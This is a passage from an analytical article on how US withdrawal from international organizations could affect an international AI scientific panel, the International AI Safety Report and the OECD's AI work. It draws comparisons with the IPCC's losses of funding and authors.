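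Two of the listed bodies, however, are close to the Panel: the UN University, whose staff help edit the Panel's reports, and the Chief Executives Board, through which the heads of UN agencies coordinate their work, including work on AI. American withdrawal from the university should have little effect on the Panel, because the university is not funded by UN dues and its staff were still helping the Panel six months after the order.

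The Panel's absence from the list is little reassurance, because governments are not members, so the United States had nothing to withdraw from. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also said that the review of other organizations was continuing.

The American government has criticized the OECD more openly. On his first day back in office, Trump declared that the OECD's global tax agreement had no force in the United States. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 named the OECD among the international bodies that had proposed rules for AI, and said that too many such efforts promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct. But the plan advised American officials to use their position in international bodies to argue for a different approach, and did not recommend leaving.

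The tax dispute shows why staying in the OECD may suit the United States better than leaving. In January 2026, the countries negotiating there agreed to exempt American multinationals from much of the global minimum tax. A government outside the organization would have found it harder to get that concession. If the United States treats the OECD's AI work the same way, pressure from American delegates to change that work should concern the staff more than the loss of American dues.

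### Where the comparison with climate science breaks down

The IPCC's experience suggests that an international body can keep its American scientists after the US government leaves. The IPCC kept its American authors because universities could nominate them without the government's help. The Panel and the Safety Report are in an even stronger position, because scientists can join either one without any government's nomination. A new US order could stop federal employees from taking part, but most of the Americans in each project work outside the federal government.

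The IPCC has used its reserves to keep operating while it adjusts to the loss of its American funds. It started 2025 with enough to cover about two and a half years of spending at that year's rate. Neither the Panel nor the Safety Report is known to have any reserves. If Germany left the Panel or Britain dropped the Safety Report, the staff would have months to find a replacement, depending on how much the departing government had paid. The IPCC's experience therefore suggests that both projects should be concerned about losing money from governments that now support them.

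Both AI projects probably cost less to run than the IPCC, and one foundation or medium-sized country could presumably rescue either. But a rescue might not come, since no one rescued the IPCC's general fund. The Panel's secretariat could improve its chances by publishing a yearly budget divided into set shares, so that a new donor could pay a particular share, as Bloomberg did at the climate convention.

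The AI bodies also publish more often than the IPCC. A ten-month delay is a minor problem for an IPCC report that takes six or seven years, but it would take up most of the Panel's yearly cycle, and the AI findings might be out of date by the time they appeared. But the Panel's members do not need 195 governments to approve their timetable, so no single government can hold up the writing for three years. Of the three AI efforts, the OECD's work is the most vulnerable to a deadlock like the IPCC's, because OECD members must agree on a programme and a budget every two years.

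The biggest difference between the IPCC and an AI safety body is what they study. The early IPCC reports depended on American agencies' satellites and ocean measurements, and cuts to those programmes could harm climate science far more than the loss of $1.7 million. But as Skea pointed out, a growing share of climate research comes from Europe, China and India, while most of the leading AI models still come from American and Chinese developers. When an order took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, no group of universities could have worked around it.

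When the United States leaves, China's influence usually grows. China pays more to the climate convention, promised new money to the WHO, and helped to settle the IPCC's budget in December by changing sides. Bloomberg Law's *Major United Nations Report Faces Budget Woes Amid US Pull Back* (2026) had noted in April that the American absence left room for China and European countries to play bigger roles. This shift is mostly a question of who pays for a climate panel, but it is more awkward for an AI panel because China is home to the main competitors of the American companies whose products the scientists assess. Chinese money could keep the Panel open, but it would also make it easier for an American government to dismiss its findings.
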